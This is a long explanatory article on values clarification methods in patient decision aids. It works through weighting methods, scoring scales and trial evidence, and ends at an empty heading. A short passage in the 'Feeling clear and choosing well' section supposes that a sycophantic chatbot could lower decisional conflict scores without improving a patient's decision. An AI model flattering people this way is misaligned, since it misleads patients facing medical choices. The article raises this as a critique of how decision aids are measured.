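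**Adaptive conjoint analysis** reduces the burden by tailoring the questions. The user first ranks or rates the attributes and the possible levels of each, and the program uses these answers to decide which combinations to show next. If the knee patient's answers show that cost hardly matters, the program can ask less about it. This was the most popular method in van Til and colleagues' review, used in 16 of the 50 studies. Researchers have tried it with knee patients, including in a trial where 87 people aged 60 or over considered five treatments for knee pain. The method relies heavily on the early answers, since a mistake there affects which questions come later.

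The **threshold technique** is related to these methods but simpler. The patient chooses between two treatments, and the program changes one attribute until the patient switches. Someone who would accept surgery with six weeks of rehabilitation might still accept it with ten weeks but refuse it with fourteen. The result is a trade-off in ordinary units, which patients may find easier to discuss with a surgeon than a percentage. However, each round covers only one attribute.

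### Putting a number on a state of health

Two older methods from health economics value a whole state of health, such as living with a painful knee.

In the **standard gamble**, the patient imagines choosing between living with the knee as it is for the rest of their life and taking a gamble that brings full health with probability *p* and immediate death with probability 1 − *p*. The interviewer or program varies *p* until the patient has no preference between the two. If *p* is then 0.95, life with the bad knee has a value of 0.95 on a scale where death is 0 and full health is 1.

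The **time trade-off** replaces the risk of death with a shorter life. A patient who expects to live another 20 years says how many of those years they would give up to spend the rest in full health. Someone who would give up one year values life with the bad knee at 19/20, or 0.95.

A decision analysis can take these values, multiply each possible outcome's value by its probability, and add up the results for each option. This is an advantage over rating, which does not directly account for how likely each outcome is. Pignone and colleagues describe a trial that used the standard gamble in this way with 217 people deciding whether to take drugs for high blood pressure.

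But the questions don't match the decision facing a person with a sore knee, who is not being offered perfect health at the risk of sudden death. The answers also mix how bad the knee is with other things, such as a dislike of gambling. A patient who refuses any gamble with death, however good the odds, gets a value of 1 for the bad knee, as if it were no worse than full health, even if the knee hurts every day.

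### Stories and conversation

In **social matching**, the user reads about or watches several people making the decision and picks the one they most identify with, without using any numbers. A knee patient might see a shopkeeper who chose surgery because she could no longer stand all day, and a grandfather who put it off because he was looking after his wife. This can remind users of values that a list of medical outcomes leaves out, such as duties to other people. It depends on someone in the set resembling the user in the ways that matter. Users may also pick someone because he or she is likeable, rather than because they share that person's values.

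An **open discussion** is a conversation about what matters to the patient, perhaps starting from a list of topics. In one trial that Pignone and colleagues reviewed, women with heavy periods went through a list of concerns and discussed them. The other person can respond with a question that no developer thought of in advance, which makes this the method closest to what a chatbot already does. It depends on the other person listening well and having enough time. Witteman and colleagues report that some researchers think an unhurried conversation is the best method for at least some patients, though the trials of open discussion have not had impressive results.

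### Adding up the score

**Multicriteria decision analysis** calculates how well each option fits the user's weights. The weights may come from rating, point allocation or several of the other methods, so it is as much an umbrella term as a separate technique. Witteman and colleagues classify a rating exercise as multicriteria decision analysis if a program uses the ratings to calculate and show which option fits best, and as a rating scale otherwise.

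The usual formula is a weighted average:

An option's total is the sum of its scores on every attribute, each multiplied by that attribute's weight.

The weights add up to 100%, and the scores run from 0 (worst) to 100 (best). All the figures in the following example are invented.

| Attribute | Surgery | Medication with physiotherapy | First patient's weights | Second patient's weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
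| Pain relief | 80 | 50 | 60% | 75% |
| Ease of recovery | 20 | 90 | 25% | 15% |
| Safety | 60 | 95 | 15% | 10% |

For the first patient, surgery scores 0.60 × 80 + 0.25 × 20 + 0.15 × 60 = 48 + 5 + 9 = **62**. Medication with physiotherapy scores 30 + 22.5 + 14.25 = **66.75**, so it fits this patient better.

For the second patient, surgery scores 60 + 3 + 6 = **69** and medication with physiotherapy scores 37.5 + 13.5 + 9.5 = **60.5**, so surgery fits this patient better.

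The weights determine how much of one benefit a patient would trade for another. For the first patient, one point of pain relief is worth 2.4 points of recovery, because 60 divided by 25 is 2.4. For the second patient, it is worth five. Surgery scores 30 points better on pain relief and 70 points worse on recovery. For the first patient, the gain in pain relief is worth 72 points of recovery, which barely offsets the 70 lost, so surgery's lower safety score puts it behind. For the second patient, the same gain is worth 150 points of recovery, and surgery comes out well ahead.

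The simpler methods would lose information about these two patients. Both would rank pain relief first, recovery second and safety third, so a ranking exercise would give them the same result. If both had rated all three attributes 10 out of 10, the weights would be equal and medication would score higher for both, at 78.3 to 53.3.

A sensitivity analysis is the standard way to check how firm the result is. It means changing the weights a little to see whether the top option changes. *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases* (2024), guidance for British officials, includes an example in which the top two options swap places when one weight rises from 50% to 60% and two others are reduced slightly. In the knee example, suppose the first patient raises the weight on pain relief from 60% and keeps the other two in the same proportion to each other. Surgery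 takes the lead when that weight reaches a point between 65% and 66%. Few people could say with confidence that pain relief counts for 60% of their decision and not 66%, so the two options are close for this patient.

### What the weights and scores mean

In the formula, the weight for safety must reflect how much moving from the bottom to the top of the safety scale matters compared with doing the same on the other scales. A patient who sees "safety: 15%" may object that safety matters far more than that, because it is natural to read the weight as the importance of safety in general.

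The British guidance explains this with a family choosing a car. Safety is very important to them, but if all the cars they are looking at are about equally safe, safety should get a low weight because it can't help them choose. **Swing weighting** is one way to obtain suitable weights. The patient considers a change from worst to best on each attribute, gives 100 to the change that matters most, then scores the other changes against it. If pain relief gets 100, recovery 42 and safety 25, dividing each score by the total of 167 gives the first patient's weights of 60%, 25% and 15% after rounding.

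A slider labelled "How important is safety to you?" measures the weight the formula needs only if the user also knows how much the options differ in safety. This is a good reason to put the exercise after the information about the options. For the same reason, asking users about their values at the start of a conversation, before anyone has mentioned the options, is a poor way to get weights.

The performance scores also involve judgement. Rehabilitation may in fact take three months, but a score of 20 for it is an opinion about how bad three months is. In an aid with fixed scores, that opinion is the developers'. The retired walker from earlier, who could spend those months reading, might score them 50, while the plasterer might score them 5.

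*The development and utility of a multicriteria patient decision aid* (2022) describes a real tool of this kind for arthritis of the knee and hip, with a short form and a longer, more customisable one. The 625 people who completed the short form were volunteers from an arthritis website, so they may not be typical. Across both forms, users rated serious side effects, pain and function as the most important outcomes. Real patients may therefore give safety much more weight than either invented patient does.

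### Counting something twice, or not at all

Suppose the developers of the knee aid add walking without pain as a fourth attribute, which sounds reasonable because patients do talk about walking. If it only measures pain relief again, surgery will score 80 on it and medication 50, the same as before. The first patient gives it the same importance as pain relief. When the program rescales the four weights to add up to 100%, the two pain attributes together have 75%, and surgery wins by 68.75 to about 60.5. The program is then, in effect, using the second patient's values for the first patient, who has not changed her mind about anything.

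This is **double counting**. The British manual has a test for it. In this case, the user would imagine two treatments with identical pain relief, recovery and safety, one of which lets them walk further. If they would prefer that one, walking has some value of its own and may deserve a place on the list. If they can't see why they would, walking is probably pain relief counted again. The user has to take the test, because the result depends on their values. A chatbot could easily make the same mistake by picking out "wanting independence", "needing freedom" and "not being tied down" as separate values from someone's account of a relationship.

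A **missing attribute** has the opposite effect, because leaving it out is the same as giving it a weight of zero. The second patient got 69 for surgery and 60.5 for medication from a list that didn't include keeping the choice open. Someone who tries physiotherapy can still have the operation next year, but the operation can't be undone. If surgery scores 0 on this attribute and medication scores 100, a weight of only 10% (with the other weights shrunk to make room) changes the totals to 62.1 for surgery and 64.45 for medication, so medication now ranks first even though the arithmetic was correct both times.

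Witteman and colleagues caution that methods with preset attributes may not let users add missing ones. Van Til and colleagues found that users could add attributes in only three of 50 studies and could choose them from a set list in two more. Thirteen of the 50 studies did not report how developers chose the attributes, and only four mentioned overlap as a reason for removing one.

Even if the list of attributes is complete and has no repetition, a weighted average works only if the user can score each attribute without knowing the scores on the others. The British manual gives the example of a trifle, since nobody's enjoyment of one is the sum of their separate enjoyment of jelly, custard and sponge. A knee patient might say that three months of rehabilitation would be fine if it got her back to the hills, and unbearable if it didn't. Her score for recovery depends on the result for pain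 relief, and no pair of fixed weights can capture that. The manual suggests merging such attributes into one, for instance "what I go through and what I get for it", or using a more complicated model.

### When a loss cannot be made up

The weighted average is a **compensatory** rule, which means that a large enough gain on one attribute can make up for any loss on another. In the second patient's case, better pain relief made up for a hard recovery and lower safety.

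Under a **non-compensatory** rule, an option's advantages cannot make up for certain losses. *Clarifying values* (2013), an earlier review for the IPDAS Collaboration, gives the example of a threshold that an option must meet to stay under consideration. Suppose the second patient is the plasterer, and he will lose his business if he takes more than six weeks off. Surgery would keep him off work longer than that, so it drops out despite its score of 69, because pain relief can't make up for losing the business. A patient whose religion forbids blood transfusions may likewise rule out an operation if the surgeon can't promise to operate without one.

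A weight is the wrong way to express the plasterer's limit on recovery time. Giving recovery an enormous weight would produce the same result in this one comparison, but it would also make a treatment with two weeks off work beat one with three almost regardless of how much pain each left him in. That isn't his view, because he is willing to accept more weeks off work for more pain relief, up to the sixth week.

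People often seem to use both kinds of rule. Pignone and colleagues describe image theory, which holds that people first screen out options that conflict with their principles, quickly and perhaps without noticing, and then weigh the rest. The British guidance similarly recommends that officials discard options that fail a minimum standard before they do any weighting. An exercise could easily copy this by asking users, before the sliders appear, whether there is anything they could not accept.

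The manual says most public decisions allow trade-offs, but there may be exceptions, "perhaps where ethical issues are central". It also warns that purely non-compensatory methods are not very good at separating options in practice. Thresholds may leave three acceptable treatments and no way to choose between them, or no acceptable treatment. Small changes in where people set the thresholds can also change the result. If the plasterer's limit turns out to be a guess, and he could manage twelve weeks with some help from his brother, a strict rule has excluded a treatment he would have preferred.

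Most of the methods above are compensatory or can easily become so. Rating and point allocation can't record a veto unless the designers add a way to do it. In a choice experiment, a patient who always refuses the treatment with the longer recovery may have a fixed limit or may just care a lot about recovery, and a standard analysis will treat either as a very high weight. Pros and cons lists and open discussion let the user say "that one rules it out", but the other person or the program then has to treat the remark as a veto rather than as one more item on the list.

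### Showing which option fits best

Of the 61 exercises in Pignone and colleagues' review, 24 showed users a result, 25 left them to infer it, and ten gave no result. The more quantitative methods in van Til and colleagues' review nearly always gave users a personal result, but it was usually a summary of what mattered to them. Only 18 of the 50 studies showed how well real options fitted the user, with phrases such as "your best match is…". Of the 16 studies that used adaptive conjoint analysis, three did this. The others asked users a fairly sophisticated set of questions but left them to work out which option fitted their answers.

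*Exploring Values Clarification and Health-Literate Design in Patient Decision Aids* (Ayre, Jenkins and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool for people considering surgery for sciatica (leg pain from a pinched nerve). Users move a slider between opposing statements, for example that the pain is manageable, which suggests trying other options first, or that it isn't, which suggests surgery. Each answer becomes a bar on a chart, which re-sorts to keep the strongest reasons at the top. If the answers favor one option, it appears in darker text. Users can reword the statements and add their own reasons. They then choose an option and see a message about whether it fits their answers.

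This design needs no separate performance scores, because each slider already points towards one option or the other. That makes it easy to follow, but it also means that the developers have decided which option each answer favours, and that the design would be harder to use with five options than with two.

One reason to show people how well each option fits their values is that they are bad at this sort of arithmetic. Few people could tell from the knee table that the first patient should lean towards medication. According to the British manual, people who read such a table without weights tend to add up the entries as if they all mattered equally, or reject an option for one weak score. In the trials, too, multicriteria decision analysis did best at getting people to choose in line with their stated values, although Witteman and colleagues suspect this is partly because it shows people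 which option matches those values.

Decision aids are meant to be non-directive, but "your best match is surgery" sounds a lot like a recommendation. The usual defence, that the weights are the user's own, is only half convincing because somebody else chose the attributes, set the scores and decided that gains on one attribute should make up for losses on another. A user who sees only the name of the winning treatment can't check those choices or tell whether it led by 4.75 points or 40. Leaving users to infer the best match themselves avoids the false authority but not the other faults, since a chart with a missing attribute is incomplete whether or not it names a winner.

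On balance, it seems better to show the fit, provided the user can also see and change the weights and scores behind it. The result is then useful even when the user disagrees with it. If surgery comes out as the better fit and the second patient is dismayed, she may have left something off the list, such as being able to change her mind, or she may have a limit that the weights could not express.

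## How success is measured and what the trials found

Researchers judge a decision aid by the quality of the decisions people make with it. They test what people knew when they chose, ask how they felt about the decision, and check whether the choice fitted what they had said mattered to them. Some also ask about regret months later. Counting how many users have surgery wouldn't show whether the aid worked, because the two patients in the knee example should choose different treatments. Comparing how their knees feel afterwards wouldn't show it either, because a patient who chose carefully may be among the few who get a serious infection, while one who tossed a coin may do very well.

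Most of the evidence is in Cochrane's review of 209 trials, *Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions* (2024). Each trial compared people who got a decision aid with people who got usual care, which could mean general information, information on another topic or nothing. Few trials measured every outcome, so each result comes from a subset of them.

| Outcome | Decision aid compared with usual care | 95% confidence interval | Trials | People |
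|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge (0–100) | 11.9 points higher | 10.6 to 13.2 | 107 | 25,492 |
| Accurate idea of the risks | 1.94 times as many people | 1.61 to 2.34 | 25 | 7,796 |
| Feeling uninformed (0–100) | 10.0 points lower | 7.7 to 12.3 | 58 | 12,104 |
| Feeling unclear about values (0–100) | 7.9 points lower | 6.0 to 9.7 | 55 | 11,880 |
| Leaving the decision to the clinician | 0.72 times as many people | 0.59 to 0.88 | 21 | 4,348 |
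| Informed choice that matches values | 1.75 times as many people | 1.44 to 2.13 | 21 | 9,377 |
| Decision regret (0–100) | 1.2 points lower | 3.05 lower to 0.59 higher | 22 | 3,707 |

A 95% confidence interval is roughly the range of true effects that fit the data. The reviewers had moderate certainty in the result on informed choices that match values, and high certainty in every other result here.

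### Knowledge and expectations

Researchers usually test knowledge with multiple-choice or true-false questions and score the answers out of 100. A gain of 11.9 points is a little more than one extra correct answer on a ten-question test. Cochrane's reviewers call this a large increase, which seems generous, although a single fact, such as how long a patient will be off work, can matter a great deal.

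There is no standard test of patients' knowledge. *Establishing the effectiveness of patient decision aids*, an earlier survey of 86 trials, found 59 knowledge measures, 36 of which researchers had written for their own trials. They had little choice, because the questions have to match the patient's condition. But the people who write the questions know what is in the aid, and the comparison group may never have seen that information. Part of the measured gain in knowledge may therefore be short-term recall of what people have just read.

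The result for risk is a ratio, which is hard to interpret without a starting figure, like the "more than doubles" in the first draft of the knee leaflet. If 30 in 100 people would have had an accurate idea of the risks under usual care, 58 in 100 would have one after using an aid. If only 5 in 100 would have had one under usual care, about 10 in 100 would after using an aid, and most people would still be wrong about the risks.

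Decision aids also made people less likely to leave the decision to the clinician. If 20 in 100 people would do so without an aid, about 14 would with one. This is an improvement if the other six wanted a say, but some patients don't want one.

### Decisional conflict

Decisional conflict is a person's felt uncertainty about a choice. The usual measure is the Decisional Conflict Scale, which O'Connor (1993), in *User Manual*, sets out in full. The person reads 16 statements and marks each from 0 for "strongly agree" to 4 for "strongly disagree". The statements belong to five subscales:

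- **informed** (three statements), such as "I know the benefits of each option";
- **values clarity** (three), such as "I am clear about which benefits matter most to me";
- **support** (three), such as "I am choosing without pressure from others";
- **uncertainty** (three), such as "I feel sure about what to choose";
- **effective decision** (four), such as "I expect to stick with my decision".

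To get the total, researchers add up the 16 marks, divide by 16 and multiply by 25. The result runs from 0 (no conflict) to 100 (extremely high conflict). They score each subscale the same way, dividing by its number of statements.

Suppose the plasterer has read about his options and has a helpful doctor, so he agrees with the statements on information and support. He neither agrees nor disagrees that he is clear about his values or that he has made an effective decision, and he disagrees that he is certain. His marks are 3 + 3 + 6 + 8 + 9 = 29, which converts to a score of about 45. According to O'Connor, people who score below 25 tend to act on their decision, while people who score above 37.5 tend to delay or feel unsure about carrying it out. Someone who agreed with all 16 statements would score 25.

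Two of the results in the table come from these subscales. Each subscale has three statements, and moving one step on one of them, say from "neither agree nor disagree" to "agree", changes the score by 8.3 points. The aids therefore made a real but modest difference to how people felt. The average person who used one felt clearer about their values by slightly less than one step on one statement, and better informed by slightly more than one step.

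Lower decisional conflict may not always be better. O'Connor says conflict is more likely when the stakes are high, the outcomes are uncertain and the person has to give up one good thing for another. Someone who feels no conflict about such a decision may have thought it through, or may not have noticed the trade-off. In *Rethinking the objectives of decision aids*, Nelson, Han and colleagues question whether reducing decisional conflict is an appropriate test of a decision aid at all.

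O'Connor supports the scale with research in which people with higher scores were more likely to change their minds, put off the decision and express regret. In another study, people with higher scores were more likely to blame their doctor for a bad outcome. But these are correlations, and a harder decision could cause both the high score and the later regret. If so, a tool that lowered the score might not reduce the regret.

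Scores also depend on when conflict is measured. A person's conflict might rise on the day of the diagnosis, when they learn that there are three treatments rather than one, then fall over the fortnight before their appointment with the surgeon. *Decisional Conflict Scale Use over 20 Years*, a review of studies that used the scale, found that most did not report when in the process they had measured conflict, which makes their scores difficult to interpret.

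### Informed choice

The Multidimensional Measure of Informed Choice combines a person's knowledge, their attitude to the option and what they actually do. It is meant to identify cases where someone knows the facts but chooses something they don't want, or chooses what they want for mistaken reasons. It works best where there is one thing to accept or refuse, such as a screening test. A choice counts as informed if the person has good knowledge and either favours the option and accepts it or opposes it and refuses it. The other six combinations count as uninformed.

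Joan, an invented patient, is 64 and has received a home testing kit for bowel cancer. She gets eight of ten factual questions right, and the pass mark is six, so her knowledge counts as good. She then rates having the test on four scales, such as harmful to beneficial, each running from 1 to 7. Her ratings add up to 9, below the midpoint of 16, so her attitude counts as negative. She sends off the kit anyway because her daughter keeps asking about it. Under this measure, her choice is uninformed because it doesn't match her attitude, and it would have been informed if she had thrown the kit away.

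"Uninformed" is a strange word for Joan, who knows more about the test than most people do. She may even have acted on something she values, since sparing her daughter worry could matter more to her than avoiding an unpleasant test, and the four scales did not measure that. The cut-offs are also rather arbitrary. If Joan had thrown the kit away, her choice would have counted as informed, but three more wrong answers would have made it uninformed, even though her reasons were the same.

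The measure treats a well-informed refusal as a success, which is right for a preference-sensitive decision but can worry people who run screening programmes. In *A decision aid to support informed choices about bowel cancer screening*, Smith, Trevena and colleagues tested an aid for adults with low education and literacy in New South Wales. People's knowledge improved, but fewer of them had the test. A commentary on the trial, *A decision aid to support informed choice about bowel cancer screening*, notes that regular testing of this kind reduces deaths from bowel cancer by up to 27% among those who use it. A supporter of informed choice and a public health official could therefore reasonably disagree about whether the same results were a success or a setback.

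### Values congruence

Values congruence is the match between what a person said mattered and what they chose. It is the outcome closest to the purpose of a decision aid, but also the hardest to measure, because researchers have to work out which option a person's stated values favour, and there is more than one way to do that.

Researchers could disagree about whether the first knee patient's choice matched her values. A weighted average of her priorities put medication slightly ahead of surgery, so if she chose medication, a researcher using that average would call her choice congruent. Another researcher might look only at the attribute she cares about most, pain relief, and expect her to choose surgery because it relieves pain best. That researcher would call the same choice incongruent.

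Partly for this reason, few trials report the match between values and choice. In the earlier survey of 86 trials, only 13 did, and six of those used the measure of informed choice. *Are We Improving?*, a later survey, found that 12 of 49 newer trials measured the match, compared with 36 that measured knowledge. Recent reviewers still concentrate on the easier outcomes. In *Effects of Decision Aids on Decision Knowledge, Conflict, and Satisfaction*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) searched for trials of cancer decision aids up to November 2025 and examined only the three outcomes named in the title.

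Cochrane's figure of 1.75 comes from 21 of the 209 trials. If 40 in 100 people would make an informed choice in line with their values under usual care, about 70 would with a decision aid. The reviewers have only moderate confidence in this figure because so few trials supplied results. The teams that measured whether choices matched values may also have thought harder about values than the other teams, and so built better aids.

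A further problem is that the number of choices that are both informed and congruent can rise even when the match between values and choices stays the same. Imagine a trial with 100 people in each group, 70 of whom choose in line with their values whether or not they get an aid. The aid raises the share who pass the knowledge test from 40% to 70%. If knowledge and congruence are unrelated, the number of people who have both rises from 28 to 49, which is 1.75 times as many. These numbers are invented, and nobody has shown that the real result arose in this way. The Cochrane figure is still good evidence that decision aids work as a whole, but this possibility makes it much weaker evidence that they help people act on their values.

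### Regret and time with the doctor

Decision regret is distress or remorse about a past choice. In *Validation of a Decision Regret Scale*, Brehaut, O'Connor and colleagues (2003) introduced a scale for it because they could find no reliable measure for healthcare decisions. People rate five statements from 1 (strongly agree) to 5 (strongly disagree): it was the right decision, they regret the choice, they would make it again, it did them a lot of harm, and it was wise. Researchers reverse the answers about regret and harm so that a high number always means more regret, then convert the answers linearly to a 0–100 scale and average them.

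Suppose a patient gets a bad infection after a knee replacement. She agrees that surgery was the right decision and a wise one, is neutral on whether she regrets it and whether she would choose it again, and agrees that it did her a lot of harm. Her five converted answers are 25, 25, 50, 50 and 75, which average to a score of 45. If the operation had gone well, the same decision might have scored close to 0. The scale therefore reflects luck as well as the quality of the decision, and the statement about harm does so almost by design.

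Anyone who plans to use the scale should check the scoring instructions. PhenX Toolkit's *Data Collection Worksheet*, written for research teams adding the scale to their studies, omits the reversal and has users add the scores instead of averaging them. Under those rules, a completely satisfied patient would score 200 on a scale with an intended maximum of 100.

Cochrane treats regret as a possible harm of decision aids. This makes sense, because a person who chose between three treatments knows what they turned down and may feel responsible if things go badly. In the trials, though, people given aids reported slightly less regret on average. Moving one step on one of the regret scale's five statements changes the score by five points, and the average difference between the groups was about a quarter of that. The confidence interval almost rules out an increase in regret, but it also makes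 a useful reduction unlikely.

Some trials may have measured regret too early. Witteman and colleagues mention one in which a values exercise reduced regret, but only a year after people acted on the decision. They recommend measuring conflict before the decision, congruence once the person has decided, and regret late enough to show delayed effects.

Clinicians often complain that they have no time to share decisions, and some of the trials also measured how aids affect the length of consultations. When patients used an aid before the appointment, the length of the consultation did not clearly change. Consultations were three minutes shorter on average, but the confidence interval ran from almost eight minutes shorter to two minutes longer, and the estimate came from only five trials with 420 people. When clinician and patient used the aid together, consultations were a minute and a half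 longer, in eight trials with 2,702 people. That is a small increase for one patient, but it would add 45 minutes to the day of a doctor who used an aid with 30 patients.

### What the values exercise adds

In the trials in the Cochrane review, patients in the aid group got several components together. For the knee patient, these might include the list of options, the figures for pain relief and infection, a description of recovery and a set of sliders for rating what matters. The other group might have got only a general leaflet about arthritis. If the aid group chooses better, the improvement may be due entirely to the figures, even if the sliders had no effect.

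To test a values clarification exercise such as sliders, researchers have to give everyone the same information and only some people the exercise. Witteman and colleagues found 33 articles describing 43 trials. Most isolated the exercise in this way, and a few compared one exercise with another. The comparison groups either had no values clarification or had an implicit method, such as a description of what each option is like. The reviewers treated these as the same because nearly every decision aid describes its options. Their results therefore show what an explicit exercise adds to good information about the options.

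In the 11 trials that reported the necessary numbers, the exercises reduced the share of people whose choice conflicted with their stated values by 4 percentage points, with a confidence interval from 2 to 6. For about every 25 people who do an exercise, one more chooses in line with what they said mattered. The trials' results were fairly consistent.

The exercises also reduced decisional conflict by 0.20 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's scores are spread), in 14 trials whose results varied more. One standard deviation was about 14 points on the 100-point scale in an experiment by Yılmaz, Pieterse and colleagues (2024), *Use of Adaptive Conjoint Analysis–Based Values Clarification in a Patient Decision Aid*. On that basis, an exercise lowers conflict by about three points, the equivalent of moving one step on two of the 16 statements.

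The effects are small, but a values exercise is cheap and takes a few minutes, and one better-matched choice for every 25 people is worthwhile if the choice is about surgery. Witteman and colleagues conclude that decision aids should include an explicit exercise. That seems reasonable, although the evidence has some weaknesses that matter to anyone copying the method.

### Imagined decisions and other weaknesses

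In 18 of the 43 trials (42%), people made hypothetical decisions. Several of the largest comparisons come from a single 2020 article by Witteman's own team, in which adults imagined having colon cancer and chose between two operations. Someone imagining cancer doesn't face the fear or family pressure that a patient may. The reviewers found no difference between the results for real and imagined decisions, but they say that imagined decisions heavily influenced their main findings, and they want more trials of real ones. In one trial of a decision that parents actually faced, whether to have a child vaccinated against flu, a multicriteria exercise had no effect on values congruence.

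Blinding was also poor. In a drug trial, patients don't know whether they have the drug or a dummy pill, but people can usually tell whether they have used an interactive website or read a plain leaflet. For 161 of the 209 trials, Cochrane's reviewers could not tell from the reports whether blinding was adequate. This is probably not a serious problem for measuring knowledge, since expecting to do better doesn't help people answer factual questions correctly. It matters more for measuring feelings. People who have spent 20 minutes on an exercise about their values may well say they feel clearer about them because they know the exercise was meant to have that effect.

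The good results of multicriteria decision analysis on congruence may also be somewhat circular. The program recommends medication to the first knee patient because it fits her weights, she takes the advice, and a researcher then uses similar weights to check whether her choice fits. Her choice will count as congruent even if the program left out what she cares about most. A fairer test would measure her values another way, for example in an interview with someone who had not seen the program's result.

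The evidence is mixed on whether it helps to show people how well their options match their values. In the five studies that compared exercises directly, the exercises that gave this feedback did somewhat better, and in one of those studies, 90 men who imagined having prostate cancer preferred the version that included it. But when Witteman and colleagues divided all the trials by whether the exercise showed people the implications of their values, they found no significant difference.

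**Open discussion**, the method most like a conversation with a chatbot, deserves a closer look. Its unimpressive results come from only five trials:

- Among 894 women with heavy periods, an interview about what mattered to them led to less use of the more invasive treatment, higher satisfaction and lower costs. Information without the interview did not change which treatments women had.
- In 306 people with chronic lung disease, discussion improved the quality of communication about care at the end of life.
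- Among 99 people with advanced cancer, discussion improved communication but did not reduce decisional conflict, and it increased distress.
- Discussion with 700 women who had a family history of breast or ovarian cancer changed how much importance they gave to the benefits and risks of a genetic test, but not how many intended to have it.
- In a trial with 60 women over 70, whether discussion helped relatives predict the women's wishes depended on which statistic the researchers used.

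The trial on heavy periods is encouraging, particularly because the interview achieved something that information alone did not. But according to Witteman and colleagues' summary, none of the five trials reported whether people's choices matched their values, so the case for conversation is more unproven than weak. The reviewers suggest that an unhurried, high-quality conversation may be hard to achieve in practice. A chatbot doesn't have to hurry because other patients are waiting, which removes one obstacle, but the quality of the conversation would still need testing.

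### Feeling clear and choosing well

The values clarity subscale measures whether people *feel* clear about what matters to them. Witteman and colleagues warn researchers not to use it to measure values congruence, or how well a choice matches a person's values. Two sets of experiments justify the warning by showing that people's feeling of clarity and the congruence of their choices can change separately.

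In the colon cancer experiments, people who rated attributes or listed pros and cons had lower decisional conflict than people who did neither, but their choices were no more likely to match their values.

Yılmaz and colleagues found the reverse. They asked 282 Dutch people who had had other kinds of cancer to imagine that they had early lung cancer and could choose surgery or a precise form of radiotherapy. Everyone saw the same information. One group then ranked six features of the treatments from most to least important. Another did an adaptive conjoint exercise, in which they judged 12 pairs of unlabelled treatments that differed in features such as side effects and certainty of success. A third group did no exercise. Neither exercise made people feel significantly clearer or less conflicted. But the odds of preferring the treatment that suited their values were more than twice as high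 for people who had judged the pairs as for those who had done no exercise.

This second finding is less reliable than it looks because the researchers decided to examine congruence only after collecting the data. They also worked out which treatment suited each person from a single top priority, which they took from the exercise itself for people who judged pairs and from a ranking for everyone else. Some of the difference between the groups could therefore come from measuring values in two different ways.

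The result for felt clarity is more secure. It may have arisen because people in all three groups already felt very clear, scoring about 82 out of 100 on average. Yılmaz and colleagues suggest that some of them may have been mistaken, and felt that they knew what mattered merely because they had read about the options. The average also does not show that judging pairs reduced decisional conflict for people who thought they were bad with numbers and increased it for those who thought they were good with them.

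Because conflict is a feeling, an adviser can lower it without improving the decision. Suppose the plasterer neither agrees nor disagrees with any of the 16 statements, so his score is 50. He tells a friendly adviser that he is thinking of having the operation, and the adviser replies that he knows his own mind and that it sounds like an excellent plan. He now agrees with every statement about values, support, certainty and the quality of his decision. He has learned nothing and still doesn't know that the operation will keep him off work for three months, so his three answers about information stay the same. His score still falls to about 30. The 20-point drop in this invented example is several times the average effect of a values exercise.

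An honest adviser who told the plasterer about the three months might raise his decisional conflict score. A trial that judged chatbots only by decisional conflict or satisfaction could therefore easily rank a sycophantic chatbot above a useful one. Reassurance would still benefit someone who has understood the options and knows what they want but is lying awake over the decision. Researchers can tell that person from the plasterer only if they also test what people know and check what they choose.

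### Who benefits

*A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Patient Decision Aids*, by Yen, Smith and colleagues, covers 25 trials of decision aids that included socially disadvantaged people. Compared with usual care, the aids raised knowledge by 13.9 points out of 100. That is about as much as in the Cochrane review, even though people with less schooling, or who find health information hard to follow, might be expected to get less from a tool that involves a lot of reading and some arithmetic. The aids reduced decisional conflict by 9.6 points, although the confidence interval runs from a reduction of 19 points to almost none. The number of people who remained undecided fell by about 60%, and anxiety did not change.

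Twelve of the trials compared disadvantaged people with others, and in five of them the disadvantaged people improved more, which is hopeful. But Yen and colleagues conclude that the aids did not reduce health inequalities. Only one trial measured a clinical outcome, and most followed people for only a short time. The reviewers could not work out which features of the aids had helped, so the evidence supports giving disadvantaged people a decision aid but doesn't show designers what to put in it.

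### When decision aids change what people choose

Two reviews from 2025 show how hard it is to interpret a change in people's choices. *Values Clarification Methods in Decision Support Tools for Lung Cancer Screening* (Crossnohere, Negash and colleagues, 2025) found 48 studies of 32 tools. Of the tools, 13 had an explicit values exercise and 13 had an implicit one, but only one of the explicit exercises was based on a theory of how people decide.

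In nine randomised trials, using a tool roughly doubled the odds of having lung screening. This means that if 10 in 100 people would otherwise have had a scan, about 18 would have one after using a tool. The bowel screening aid in New South Wales had the opposite effect. Crossnohere and colleagues describe the increase in lung screening as enhancing uptake, but lung screening has harms as well as benefits. More screening is a good result if people wanted it but hadn't known it was available, and a bad one if the tools made it sound better than it is, and we can't tell from the odds ratio which of these happened.

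Values clarification doesn't explain the increase in screening uptake either. Tools with explicit values exercises raised uptake, but so did tools with no values clarification, and tools with implicit methods did not account for the increase. If thinking about values had made people want screening, the tools without values clarification should not have had the same effect.

The changes were larger in dementia care. Zhong, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Decision Aids to Support Decision-Making*, reviewed 20 studies, half of them small pilots without a randomised comparison. Most of the aids were about the overall goal of care, which could be prolonging life, limited treatment or comfort. In four randomised trials, people who watched a video were much more likely to choose comfort care (odds ratio 3.81). If half would otherwise have chosen it, nearly four in five would after the video.

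It is less clear whether the care itself changed. The results for written orders not to send the patient to hospital were inconclusive, compatible with either a modest fall or a large rise. Some digital aids do increase how often wishes are documented. In a trial of nearly a thousand older people with serious or chronic illnesses, 43% of those who used an interactive website and a simple form had their wishes documented, compared with 32% of those who had only the form.

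Many people have never seen anyone with advanced dementia, and a video can show them what a written description leaves out. It can also move them more than a table of figures would, and the filmmaker chooses which patient to film and on which day. An odds ratio of 3.81 could mean that viewers came to understand what they were choosing between, or that the video persuaded them, and researchers cannot tell which from any of the scales in common use.

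## Whether the exercise reveals values or shapes them

The phrase "values clarification" suggests that people already have the relevant values and only need to see them more clearly. Values congruence depends on the same assumption, because a choice can match someone's values only if those values exist apart from the exercise that measured them. If the first knee patient gives pain relief 60 points out of 100, this assumption implies that she cared about it roughly that much before anyone asked.

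Many psychologists who study decisions think that people facing an unfamiliar choice often have no settled preference and work one out on the spot, using whatever information and questions are in front of them. They call the result a constructed preference. If they are right, two equally careful exercises could leave the same patient with different priorities, and neither result would be mistaken.

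### Evidence that people construct preferences

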